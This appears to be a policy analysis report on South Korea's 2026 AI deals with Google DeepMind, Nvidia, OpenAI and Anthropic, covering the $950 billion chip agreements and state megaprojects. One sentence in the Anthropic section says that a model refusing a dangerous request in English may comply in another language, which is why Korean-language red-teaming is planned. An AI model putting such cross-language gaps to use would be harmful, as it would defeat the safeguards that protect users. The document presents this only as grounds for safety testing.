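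The ministry wants joint research and researcher exchanges to centre on a new state institute, the National AI for Science Center, which was due to open in May 2026. Google describes its own campus as the hub for working with Korean scientists. The two can coexist, but where the work happens affects who controls it. Korea would decide who takes part at the state centre and would find it easier to keep the data and results, while Google would control the building and computers at its campus.

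### What the five systems do

Google named five systems that Korean researchers might use. The agreement expands their access to some of these systems much more than to others.

**AlphaFold** predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had already worked out. It also compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because parts of the chain that change together during evolution often touch in the folded shape. Researchers use the predictions to look for places where a drug could attach.

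More than 85,000 researchers in Korea use AlphaFold, whose predicted structures have been free online since 2021. Google proposes to "explore accelerating" predictions for proteins, DNA and RNA, which would improve on what Korea already has.

**AlphaGenome** estimates what a mutation does. Most human DNA contains no instructions for making proteins, but much of it helps control when genes switch on and how strongly. The model takes in a long stretch of DNA and predicts how active the genes in it will be. To test a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the same stretch of DNA with and without the mutation and compares the results. This can narrow thousands of differences between a patient and a healthy person down to a few worth testing in a laboratory.

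In September 2026 DeepMind released the AlphaGenome Atlas, which lists the predicted effects of about 9 billion DNA variants, according to *구글딥마인드, DNA 변이 90억개 AI로 분석…"질병 원인 신속히 찾아* (김, 2026). The human genome has about 3 billion positions, and each can change to any of three other letters, so the atlas probably covers nearly every possible single-letter change. It is useful to Korean biologists, but DeepMind made it for scientists everywhere.

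**AlphaEvolve** improves computer programs. Gemini writes many variations of a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. After many rounds, the program may be better than any that people have written. Because the method needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly and reliably, it suits K-Moonshot's work on semiconductors and energy, where engineers can simulate a circuit or a power grid. It is less suitable for medicine, because no simulation can yet show reliably whether a drug will cure a patient.

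**AI co-scientist** is a group of AI agents that work on a research question. Some agents propose hypotheses, while others criticise them, rank them and combine the best. The scientist gets a list of ideas with suggestions for testing them. Google has offered technical advice on using the system in the ministry's AI Scientist Project. Laboratories still have to do the experiments, so a country that can generate hypotheses ten times faster will soon run short of equipment and technicians unless it also automates the experiments.

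**WeatherNext** forecasts the weather in minutes. Conventional forecasts take hours on a supercomputer because they divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate the physics in each one. WeatherNext is instead trained on decades of weather records to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one. Because it is fast, forecasters can run it many times with slightly different starting conditions and count how often a typhoon reaches the coast. Grid operators could use the same forecasts to estimate the next day's wind and solar power. Models trained on past weather may be less reliable for the events that worry governments most, those more extreme than any on record.

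The agreement could make the most difference for AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist, because Google first offered both only to selected users. On 20 May 2026, three weeks after the visit, ZDNet Korea reported that the Korean government was discussing whether to adopt them. This is the clearest public sign that the memorandum led to further talks on specific systems.

Even full access would not be enough for some of the missions. The ministry plans to spend about 250 billion won ($180 million) in 2027 on developing drugs with AI, and wants development to be ten times as fast by 2035, according to 송 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 신약 개발에 2500억 투입…개발기간 90% 단축*. A new drug usually takes ten years or more to develop, and human trials take about half of that time. Even if AI did all the earlier work instantly, development would be only about twice as fast. The ministry's plan also covers late-stage trials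 and predicting toxic effects, but DeepMind's five systems mainly help with the earlier stages.

### The campus in Gangnam

Google describes the campus as "an AI-focused facility within its Seoul offices". The science ministry said Google would completely remodel its existing start-up campus in Gangnam, a business district in southern Seoul, according to Asia Business Daily's *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea*. The space is about 2,000 square metres, enough for perhaps 150 people in an ordinary office.

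Google opened the start-up campus in 2015, its third worldwide and first in Asia. By the end of 2021 it had supported more than 100 start-ups, which had raised 512.9 billion won and created over 3,300 jobs, according to Google Korea (2022). Remodelling it is a modest investment for Google and adds little floor space, so any benefit to Korea would have to come from the people in the building and the systems they can use. Start-ups are meant to share the new campus with academics and DeepMind researchers, but those that do not work on AI may find it less useful than the old one.

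#### Ten engineers

President Lee asked Google to send at least ten of its engineers to the campus. Yi quotes Kim Yong-beom as saying, in the same briefing, both that Hassabis "agreed to actively consider" sending researchers and that he "instantly accepted our request to send at least 10". Kim and Jin report only that Hassabis would consider the request, and Asia Business Daily reports only that he responded positively.

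Hassabis most likely agreed readily to consider the request, and Kim Yong-beom made this sound like a promise. Google didn't mention the engineers in its announcement the same day, which would be unlikely if it had already decided to send them.

Ten people could still make a difference. An experienced engineer knows which problems suit a system such as AlphaEvolve and why it fails on others, and published papers seldom explain this well. But much would depend on who came and for how long. Researchers who stayed for two years could train many Korean users, while sales engineers on short visits would mostly help Google find customers.

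#### The first of its kind?

Kim Yong-beom also said the campus would be Google's first of its kind in the world. Financial News calls it the first AI campus outside Britain, where DeepMind is based, and Asia Business Daily calls it DeepMind's first overseas campus.

Google opened an "AI Campus" in London in 2024, so the worldwide claim is wrong if it refers only to the name. The London campus is a two-year education pilot for local sixth-form students, aged about 16 to 18, according to HKU SPACE's *Google launches the London AI Campus* (2024). The Seoul campus has a quite different purpose, so Kim Yong-beom may have meant that no other Google site combined university research, start-ups and a government programme in this way.

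Google had opened similar places under other names. Its AI Center in Berlin opened on 5 March 2026, less than eight weeks before Hassabis came to Seoul. *We're opening the Google AI Center Berlin* (Matias, 2026) describes it as a hub where researchers from DeepMind and other parts of Google meet people from science, business and politics. In November 2025 Google DeepMind announced a research laboratory in Singapore with its own scientists and engineers. Singapore therefore got a team of DeepMind researchers before Korea, which had to request that ten researchers be sent.

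The campus was supposed to open before the end of 2026. As of early December, there was no report that it had opened or that any engineers had arrived from abroad. Google could still meet the deadline. Remodelling often runs late, so a delay of a few months would not prove that Google had lost interest.

### Safety and the three-country idea

Lee told Hassabis that the world needs more international principles for the safe use of AI. Hassabis agreed and said competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made such rules hard to establish. He suggested that countries such as Korea, Britain and Singapore urgently needed to work together on a broader framework and safety measures.

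The three countries make a sensible group. All have government AI safety institutes and are on good terms with the United States. None is trying to win the race between the two leading powers, so they may find it easier to agree. DeepMind would also have a site in each.

Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, which the three governments cannot order to slow down or withhold a model. The governments could still agree on how to test models and publish the results. Companies would have some reason to cooperate, since one shared test costs less than three different ones. Larger countries might later adopt the method if it worked. This would be useful, although well short of a binding international standard.

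In July 2026 Hassabis called for a US-led AI standards body, ZDNet Korea reported. He may see the two ideas as compatible, with smaller countries developing methods that this body then applies. For Korea, however, helping to write the rules would be very different from following rules written mainly in Washington.

The memorandum deals with safety on a smaller scale. DeepMind and the ministry plan joint research on safeguards built into models and on safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous. They also plan to discuss test methods with Korea's AI Safety Institute, the state body that assesses AI risks. Bae said at the signing that Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how deeply AI was affecting hacking and security, and that he hoped for joint research with DeepMind on safe use.

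Google links this work to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and explain how they would keep their models below those levels. The commitments are voluntary, and the memorandum adds no legal duties beyond those in Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026.

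Safety institutes benefit most from testing a model before its release, while the developer still has time to fix the problems they find. Google has given Britain's institute early access to Gemini models. Its announcement about Korea covers "research and best practices" but not early access. This part of the agreement will achieve something substantial if the Korean institute gets early access to a future Gemini model, but the institute will learn little from only exchanging papers with DeepMind that it could not have read anyway.

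### What other governments got

Korea's agreement is part of an existing Google DeepMind programme, National Partnerships for AI. Britain had signed a broader agreement in December 2025, which *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) presented as a blueprint for other countries. The British agreement gives the country's scientists priority access to DeepMind's scientific systems and includes an automated laboratory for materials research, which DeepMind planned to set up in 2026. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) also highlights the agreement's work on clean energy.

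The same month, DeepMind agreed to support the Genesis Mission, an American programme to speed up science with AI. It was one of 24 organisations to sign with the US Department of Energy, according to Kohli and Lue's *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*. DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 of the department's national laboratories early access to its AI tools, starting immediately with AI co-scientist and adding AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext in early 2026.

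American government scientists thus got a timetable for four of the five systems that, four months later, Google would only "explore" using with Korean institutions. Korea also got a remodelled office rather than a laboratory like Britain's. The United States and Britain had obvious advantages, since DeepMind's parent company is based in California and DeepMind itself in London. Even so, Google's terms for Korea do not suggest that it saw the country as an irreplaceable research partner.

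Hassabis praised Korea's chips and robots, but Google can buy those from the companies that make them without offering the state more in exchange.

### Hassabis's new role

On 5 August 2026, just over three months after the signing, Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over with the title of senior vice-president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google.

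In Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture" as AGI came closer. ZDNet Korea reported that the change formalised an existing division of work, with Kavukcuoglu running the research organisation. If so, Hassabis was already handing over daily control of DeepMind's staff when Lee was negotiating with him.

The memorandum remains in place because it is between the ministry and the company. Hassabis's informal answers are less secure. He told Lee that he would consider sending ten researchers to Seoul, but Kavukcuoglu now decides how DeepMind's researchers spend their time, and he gave Lee no such answer. The government can rely on orders that Korean companies have already placed with Nvidia and partly paid for, but the ministry has no comparable leverage over DeepMind.

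Google's reorganisation of DeepMind threatens the agreement more than Hassabis's new title does. ZDNet Korea reported that Google had dissolved the team behind AlphaFold, the work that won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and moved its members to Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared the prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic. Korea had signed the agreement to get help with biology, weather and energy, but some of the people best able to provide it were now working on a general model or for a competitor.

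Google was under pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. On 6 August it told staff that it would also move DeepMind's non-technical support teams into Google's central organisation, iNews24 reported, citing Reuters. People inside Google hoped this would help settle which projects got computing power. Scientific work with a foreign government is unlikely to come first when Gemini needs the same processors. By late November Kavukcuoglu had told the Financial Times that Google was back among the leaders, and he wanted to speed up work on AGI (이, 2026, *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*).

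DeepMind still works on science. It released the AlphaGenome Atlas a month after the reorganisation, although it must have done most of the work earlier. AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist also run on Gemini, so a better Gemini should improve both. Korean researchers would benefit if they had access.

Hassabis may now be more useful to Korea on safety. His new job covers AGI's effects on society, and ZDNet Korea expected him to take part in work on regulation and industry standards. He also has more time to pursue cooperation among Korea, Britain and Singapore, if he still favours it. He could interest Isomorphic Labs in K-Moonshot's drug mission, but it is a separate business and did not sign the memorandum. The Korean government now has to persuade Kavukcuoglu, whose main task is to improve Gemini, to provide the campus and the engineers.

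## The San Francisco summit and its $950 billion of agreements

Altman, Huang and Hassabis had all travelled to South Korea to meet Lee, but in July 2026 he went to them. He arrived in San Francisco on 24 July, at the start of a five-nation trip, and the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver joined him there. In earlier agreements, the government had mostly sought resources for Korea, such as processors, data centres or help with research. The largest agreements in San Francisco were to sell Korean chips, and Lee also asked the companies that buy them to invest in Korea.

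### Four meetings and a summit

Lee met Huang, Altman, Amodei and Tan separately that day. The table combines the accounts in The Korea Times and in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026).

| Company head | What Lee asked for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nvidia | A more central role in Korea's move to AI | A $500 billion partnership with SK, chip and memory design with Samsung and SK hynix, investment in Naver, a research laboratory |
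| Altman, OpenAI | A greater role in Korea's investment plans | Praise for Korea's importance in AI, but no new project |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Attention, investment and contributions | Hope for cooperation, including on data centres |
| Tan, Broadcom | Help in building an AI industry | An MOU with Samsung, signed at the summit |

Lee made general requests, and only Huang answered with a list. Lee also thanked Huang for the smooth supply of the GPUs promised in Gyeongju.

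More than 230 company heads, researchers, start-up founders, investors and students attended the summit at the Midway, an events venue (Nguyen, 2026, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*). Lee read his declaration on Korea's place in the AI supply chain. According to NVIDIA, Huang said the company could not have built its supercomputers without Korean HBM, and Chey of SK said Huang asks him for "more chips" every time they have dinner. Lee then watched Samsung and Broadcom sign their memorandum.

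### What the $950 billion consists of

Kim Yong-beom announced the total at a briefing in San Francisco. According to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *靑 “SK 7500억달러·삼성 2000억달러…美 반도체 기업과 9500억달러 협력* (2026), he divided it into two parts:

- Samsung and Broadcom had signed an MOU worth $200 billion over five years, under which Samsung would supply advanced memory and manufacture AI chips.
- SK had agreed to pursue the long-term supply of advanced memory, worth $750 billion over five years, to Nvidia and other large technology companies.

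More than $500 billion of SK's part is with Nvidia, as Yi (2026) notes in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*. That leaves up to $250 billion for other customers, whom Kim did not name in his summary. Microsoft is probably one of them. *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026) lists it among the companies SK expanded its ties with that day, and Microsoft's head of data centre hardware, Rani Borkar, attended Lee's dinner for the company heads.

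Most of the $950 billion is therefore money that American companies expect to pay Korean ones for chips, not foreign investment in Korea. A chip maker with a secure customer has more reason to build a factory, but Samsung or SK would have to pay for it.

Some of the money would also leave Korea. Kim described SK's $750 billion as memory supply, whereas NVIDIA (2026) says its $500 billion partnership with SK covers both memory and the construction of AI data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* (2026) interprets the $500 billion as all the business the companies expect to do together over several years. That would include SK Telecom's purchases of Nvidia processors and network equipment, and perhaps the revenue of other firms that help build the data centres.

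SK Telecom plans a data centre of up to 2 gigawatts. The figure given for Naver's 200-megawatt plan was $10 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate SK Telecom's data centre would cost about $100 billion. The price the government paid per GPU in 2026 gives a similar result, about $120 billion for 800,000 GPUs. If Kim counted the whole Nvidia partnership in his total, the expected sales of Korean chips come to about $850 billion. On this rough estimate, the headline figure probably combines what SK hopes to earn with what it plans to spend.

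#### The yearly sum

Spread over five years, the $950 billion comes to $190 billion a year. The agreements therefore seem to be worth more per year than all the chips South Korea exported in 2025, which totaled about $173 billion.

That comparison was out of date within months. Chip exports were $60.3 billion in September 2026, more than $50 billion in October and $63 billion in November, according to 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. South Korea exported about as much in chips in those three months as in all of 2025. At that pace, it would export nearly $700 billion of chips a year, and $190 billion would be a little over a quarter of that.

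SK's part also looks realistic compared with SK hynix's sales. According to Counterpoint, SK hynix took in about $58 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, or $232 billion annualized. SK's agreements average $150 billion a year, which SK hynix could reach at current output and prices by selling about two thirds of its DRAM to these customers. A year earlier, its annualized DRAM revenue was about $55 billion. The $750 billion total largely reflects the rise in DRAM prices since then, and it would shrink if prices fell.

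HBM alone cannot account for the sum. Bernstein's estimate of SK hynix's HBM revenue works out at about $30 billion a year from all customers, while $400 billion of memory for Nvidia over five years would be $80 billion a year. Higher HBM prices in 2027 should close part of that gap, but other kinds of memory would have to supply much of the rest. According to 郑 (2026), in *英伟达与韩国SK集团达成5000亿美元合作*, SK hynix and Nvidia had already agreed in June to develop memory for Vera Rubin and for Nvidia's ordinary processors, personal computers and robots.

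### Letters, memoranda and missing terms

Neither of the two largest agreements is a published supply contract. Yi writes that SK "signed long-term agreements" worth $750 billion, but NVIDIA's announcement refers to letters of intent.

| Agreement | Type of document | Who would pay whom |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung and Broadcom, $200 billion | MOU | Broadcom pays Samsung |
| SK and Nvidia, more than $500 billion | Letters of intent | Nvidia pays for memory; SK Telecom pays for processors |
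| SK and other companies, up to $250 billion | Not published | The other companies pay SK |
| Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield, $10 billion | Investment agreement with Nvidia, supply contract with Brookfield | Partly investment in Naver's data centres |
| Samsung SDS and Anthropic, no stated value | Partnership contract | Korean users of Claude pay Anthropic |

The companies published no prices, minimum quantities or cancellation terms for the chips. The announcement by SK and Nvidia ends with a notice from SK hynix that nobody should rely on it for any contract, commitment or investment decision. Samsung's figure is also a forecast. The company "envisaged" that its cooperation with Broadcom would exceed $200 billion by 2030, according to The Express Tribune's *Samsung, Broadcom sign $200b AI chip deal* (2026). The same article mentions a $16.5 billion contract, about a twelfth of the Broadcom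 figure, that Samsung won in 2025 to make chips for the car maker Tesla.

The missing terms would determine who bears the risk. A long-term memory contract protects the seller if the buyer must pay for a minimum quantity even if it doesn't take the chips, or must pay a large deposit. A price ceiling protects the buyer. If the contract fixes only the quantity and the price follows the market, sales will be half what was expected if prices halve, even when both sides meet their obligations, so a five-year total in dollars means little without a price formula.

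### What would have been sold anyway

*김용범 “삼성·SK하이닉스, 美 빅테크와 새 메모리 장기 계약 발표할 것”* (이, 2026) reports that Kim told foreign reporters the day before the summit that long-term contracts Samsung, SK hynix and Naver had already been discussing would probably be announced all at once. According to NVIDIA, its June agreement with SK hynix already covered several years of memory supply, and SK Telecom's data centre dates from the same month. Much of the $500 billion was therefore a larger version of plans the two companies had already made public.

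Critics in Korea accused the government of "putting its spoon on" the companies' table, a Korean expression for claiming a share of a meal others have prepared. Ha Joon-kyung, Lee's senior secretary for economic growth, responded on the radio on 27 July. According to 최 (2026), in *靑 “美 샌프란시스코 AI 협력, 정부 없이는 불가능”*, he agreed that private companies had the leading role but said the projects were too big for them to carry out individually. He credited the government with connecting the companies and laying the national foundations that made the cooperation possible.

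Ha's argument works better for data centres and future factories, which need the state's permits and power lines, than for memory sales. Nvidia and SK hynix had worked together for years and did not need an introduction. Most of the $750 billion in expected sales probably did not depend on Lee's trip.

The Broadcom agreement is harder to judge. It covers both HBM and communications chips made with Samsung's most advanced process. Samsung's contract chip-making business is far behind TSMC and needs large customers, so Samsung may have used its scarce memory to win manufacturing work that would otherwise have gone to Taiwan. That would be a gain for Korea, but Samsung could have offered the same combination without a president's involvement.

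The summit gave the government a large figure at a useful time. In June it had announced a domestic investment plan of more than 4,000 trillion won, and Kim promised before the trip that the new figures would help people understand the plan's scale, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *이대통령 순방서 대형 AI 계약 예고…김용범 “4700조원 맥락 이해할 숫자 나온다* (2026). Expected orders from Nvidia and Broadcom make it easier to defend spending on new chip plants, but they are weaker support than they seem because the buyers can still change their minds after construction has begun.

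### Data centres for SK Telecom and Naver

Kim also announced that Korean and foreign companies would pursue data centres with a combined 5 gigawatts and about 2 million GPUs. *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes the plan as joint investment. Kim did not give a full breakdown, but SK Telecom accounts for up to 2 gigawatts. Nvidia agreed to support the construction and to give SK Telecom priority for Vera Rubin systems. The two companies want the first part to open in 2027.

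SK Telecom could not easily pay for the $100 billion data centre alone, because its annual revenue is about 17 trillion won ($12 billion). It needs outside investors, or customers that commit to renting capacity before it builds. NVIDIA says the centre will serve demand from across the Asia-Pacific region, but neither company named a customer in the announcement. An opening in 2027 also looks optimistic, given SK Telecom's 2029 date for its share of the 260,000 GPUs.

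In a smaller and more specific project, Naver, Nvidia and the Canadian investment company Brookfield will expand Naver's data centre in Sejong to 200 megawatts, which Nvidia says is enough for about 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. Naver had already set the 200-megawatt target in June, so the main addition in July was Brookfield's involvement.

Accounts differ on where the $10 billion would go. 이데일리 described it in a headline as investment in Korean AI infrastructure, while Kim spoke of "global" AI data centres and Yi of data centres worldwide. The Sejong expansion could use the whole sum, although Huang told Lee that Nvidia would also support Naver's growth abroad. The companies did not say how much each would contribute, or whether Brookfield would own the equipment and rent it to Naver. Even if Nvidia and Brookfield paid for everything and spent it all in Korea, the $10 billion would be only about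 1% of the summit's $950 billion total, but it is still the clearest example of the foreign investment Lee had asked for.

Hyundai announced plans without giving sums. It will work with Nvidia on a standard platform that universities and start-ups can use to build and test their own robots. It also announced a plan with Waymo to manufacture self-driving cars.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic came to Korea later than OpenAI and Google. It opened its Seoul office on 17 June 2026, five weeks before the summit, and planned to work with technology companies, start-ups and research institutions (Nam, 2026, *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*). Chris Ciauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, called Korea one of the world's fastest-growing markets.

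The next day Anthropic signed an MOU with the science ministry. *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결* (박, 2026) lists three kinds of work: studying how AI changes cyberattacks and defence, testing models for safety and misuse in Korean, and "red-teaming" AI agents, or attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. Testing in Korean is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language.

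The Korea Times reported after the summit that Amodei had told Lee the two sides "will" sign an MOU on AI security and the cyber industry. The June document covers almost the same subjects, so he was probably referring to it or to a follow-up that neither side has publicised.

The ministry needs access to Anthropic's models to test them. Shortly before the Seoul office opened, Anthropic had stopped foreign nationals from using its most advanced models in response to a US government order (Nam (2026), *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). Anthropic told reporters at the opening that the problem would soon be resolved, according to 이 (2026), *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동…"수출통제 곧 해결"*. Even if Amodei promised Lee cooperation in good faith, he could still need US government permission to provide it.

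At the summit, Anthropic dealt mainly with Korean companies. Samsung SDS signed a partnership contract to sell Claude to Korean businesses, train engineers to install and run it, and help other Samsung companies use it. Samsung SDS already resells ChatGPT, so one of OpenAI's resellers will now also sell a competing product.

SK Telecom and Anthropic also agreed to pursue a data centre project of about a gigawatt in Korea. SK Telecom has been a shareholder in Anthropic since 2023, and a telephone company would need a customer like a large AI developer before building on this scale. Kim gave no site, date or sum, and the project may overlap with the 2 gigawatts that SK Telecom is planning with Nvidia. If Anthropic rented a gigawatt, that would be 25 times the combined initial capacity of the two data centres that OpenAI has failed to start.

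### Laboratories and venture capital

Nvidia and KAIST announced a joint laboratory at KAIST's graduate school of AI in Seoul. It will work on AI agents for the Korean language and Korean industry, using Nemotron, Nvidia's family of freely available models, and computing power from Nvidia's cloud partners. Nvidia committed to funding and training Korean researchers there over several years, but did not give an amount. Its claim that this is the first joint AI laboratory between a Korean university and a global technology company is doubtful, since KAIST, Intel and Naver had announced a joint AI research centre in 2024.

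Nvidia is also planning technology centres with Seoul National University and with KAIST's mechanical engineering department, the latter for physical AI. The laboratory's main benefit for Korea is that researchers could do well-funded work without moving to California. Nvidia gains early contact with these researchers, who will learn to build on its models and processors.

Huang went further in his meeting with Lee, promising that Nvidia would set up an "AI Frontier Lab" in Korea and that leading researchers would move there from California, Asia Business Daily reported. Nvidia's account of the summit does not mention the move. Huang may have meant the KAIST laboratory or a separate one, and he did not say how many researchers would move. Lee had asked Google for ten engineers in April and received a similar answer. Huang left Nvidia in November, which weakened his promise.

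On 25 July the National Pension Service, the state pension fund, signed MOUs on investment with six Silicon Valley venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Sequoia Capital. They discussed investing more in Korean start-ups, but also elsewhere. If the fund puts money into the firms' ordinary funds, Korean pension savings will mostly finance American companies. That may earn good returns for pensioners, but it would send Korean money abroad, whereas Lee had asked Amodei the day before for investment in Korea.

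### Demand since the summit

By early December 2026, none of the companies had announced a final supply contract for any part of the $950 billion. Huang, who had told Lee about the largest agreement, had left Nvidia. After he left, Nvidia's assurances to the government were mainly about the GPUs it is selling to Korea, not the memory it plans to buy there.

Investors had become more doubtful by then. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the worst day partly to worries about how AI companies would finance their spending and what it would earn them.

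Despite the fall in the shares, Korea's chip exports reached a record in November, 265% higher than a year earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record* reports that the trade ministry credited strong demand for HBM and data centre storage, along with higher prices. Exports of computers, which include the solid-state drives used in data centres, rose 410%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026).

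The two sets of figures are compatible because they refer to different periods. November's exports mostly reflect earlier orders for data centres already under construction. Share prices reflect what investors expect over several years, the period the San Francisco agreements also cover. The record exports show that the shortage was not over in November 2026, but they are weak evidence of how much memory Nvidia will want in 2029.

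Contract prices may show a slump earlier than exports do. The price of a standard DDR5 memory chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November, but November's 2% increase was the smallest of the four monthly rises. The price of flash memory, which stores data in solid-state drives, fell by 8% in November, from $30.60 to $28.20. This suggests that buyers had begun to resist high prices for some kinds of memory, though one month's fall in one product is not a slump.

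If AI spending fell, cloud companies would order fewer GPUs, Nvidia would need less memory, and SK hynix would have to cut its prices or output. More than half of the $950 billion depends on Nvidia alone. SK would also be hurt through SK Telecom, which would have fewer customers for a very expensive data centre. The National Pension Service, already a large shareholder in Samsung and SK hynix, would increase its exposure to such a fall by backing Silicon Valley's AI start-ups.

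The country as a whole also has much at stake, because chips made up 51.8% of all exports in November. If chip revenue halved, total exports would fall by about a quarter, though growth in other exports, which were up 35%, would offset some of the loss. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, responded to the November record by promising to develop sources of growth beyond semiconductors, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). If the companies carry out the San Francisco agreements, however, Korea will depend on AI spending for longer, and more of that spending will come from a handful of American customers.

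## What the state offers: electricity, land, money and rules

Samsung and SK need new factories to make all the chips that Lee promised in San Francisco. Those factories need electricity, water, land and permits, which depend largely on the state. On 29 June 2026, less than four weeks before the summit, Lee presented a plan for three "megaprojects" in chips, AI data centres and physical AI, and his ministers set out what the state would supply.

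### Who pays for the megaprojects

The headline figure for the mega development projects is 4,755 trillion won, or about $3.1 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says mega development projects are for future, not approval ratings* (2026). The money would come from companies and is more than six times the government's 2026 budget. Samil PwC's *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026) breaks it down into 2,655 trillion won from Samsung and 2,100 trillion won from SK, including some investments they had already planned. The government presented the plan as a boost for the provinces, but about 2,630 trillion won, more than half the total, would go to chip plants in Yongin and Pyeongtaek, in the capital area south of Seoul.

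Projects in the provinces make up most of the government's total of 1,461 trillion won. The table combines Samil PwC's figures with the time periods given in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae, 2026).

| Project | Won | Period | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four memory plants in the south-west | 800 trillion | No end date | Samsung, SK hynix |
| HBM plants in the Chungcheong region | 81 trillion | No end date | Samsung, SK hynix |
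| First 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centres | 550 trillion | To 2029 | SK, Naver and GS, an energy and retail group |
| Next-generation chips | 30 trillion or more | 15 years | The government |

*Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), on the presidential office's website, gives a total of 1,558 trillion won. The extra 97 trillion may be for physical AI, which Samil PwC does not list separately. SK would add 10 gigawatts of data centres in a second stage, by 2035.

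Three days before the announcement, Kim Yong-beom denied that the government had made up the investment figures, according to Sung (2026), in *Kim Yong-beom, after meeting Kim Eo-jun, says, "The investment scale that will*. At autumn 2026 prices, Samsung and SK hynix were taking in about $128 billion a quarter from DRAM, or more than 700 trillion won a year. The 4,755 trillion won total equals nearly seven years of those sales. No memory maker can invest all its revenue, and these sales would shrink quickly if prices fell, so the total is realistic only over a long period in which the boom continues.

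The government also wants to double memory output within five years, partly by bringing forward the last plants in Yongin by seven to twelve years (여, 손 and 이, 2026, *韓 대도약 전환점"…서남권 800兆 반도체·AI센터 띄운다(종합)*). If it succeeds, the memory shortage that gives Korea bargaining power will ease.

### What the state adds

The 2027 budget proposal contains 21.3 trillion won for the megaprojects, almost twice the 2026 amount (Jun, 2026, *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*). Ten years of spending at that rate would come to about 15% of the government's 1,461 trillion won total. The state can afford this while the boom lasts, because it expects an additional 162.3 trillion won in tax revenue in 2027.

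Tax relief could be worth more than this direct spending. Since 2025, large companies have been able to cut their corporate tax by 20% of what they spend on qualifying chip-making facilities. If half of the 800 trillion won for the south-western plants qualified, Samsung and SK hynix would save 80 trillion won, nearly four times the megaproject budget for 2027. They would get this relief only on money they had spent, and only if parliament kept the tax credit in force.

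Companies that need outside finance can turn to the National Growth Fund, which combines public and private money. The fund plans to invest more than KRW50 trillion in high-tech industry over five years, according to the Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026).

Samsung and SK hynix can raise money through loans or chip sales, but they can't build a national power grid. At the June briefing, the climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, promised 6.3 gigawatts of power and 650,000 tons of water for the south-western chip plants. The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects* (2026) reports that he also promised more than 8 gigawatts for data centres. The government also plans to ease land-use rules and cut the time it takes to develop an industrial site by more than half.

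The first of these promises has already led to an agreement. On 12 August the state-controlled power company, KEPCO, agreed to supply the plants in the south-west (Honam in Korean) with 3 gigawatts from 2029 and more than 6 gigawatts later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KEPCO to Supply 3GW to 'Honam Semiconductor' from 2029*.

Conservative opponents objected that companies, not the government, should choose where to build factories, and doubted that the south-west had enough power, water, skilled workers and suppliers. President Lee replied that he would have launched the projects before the local elections of 3 June if he had wanted to raise his approval ratings. His reply addressed the charge of electoral timing but not the doubts about the region. Samsung's head, Lee Jae-yong, said Gwangju was a candidate because he expected power, water, workers and incentives there. The state's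 offer seems to have influenced Samsung's choice, and Samsung has a good reason to reconsider if the power comes late.

Part of the offer depended on new laws. In July the ruling party promised bills on regulatory free zones, water supply and industrial sites (Financial News, 2026). In late August it was still presenting an outline of the legislation, according to Kim's *Ruling Party's Outline for Support Law for 3 Major Mega Projects* (2026).

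### Why the Seoul area is short of electricity

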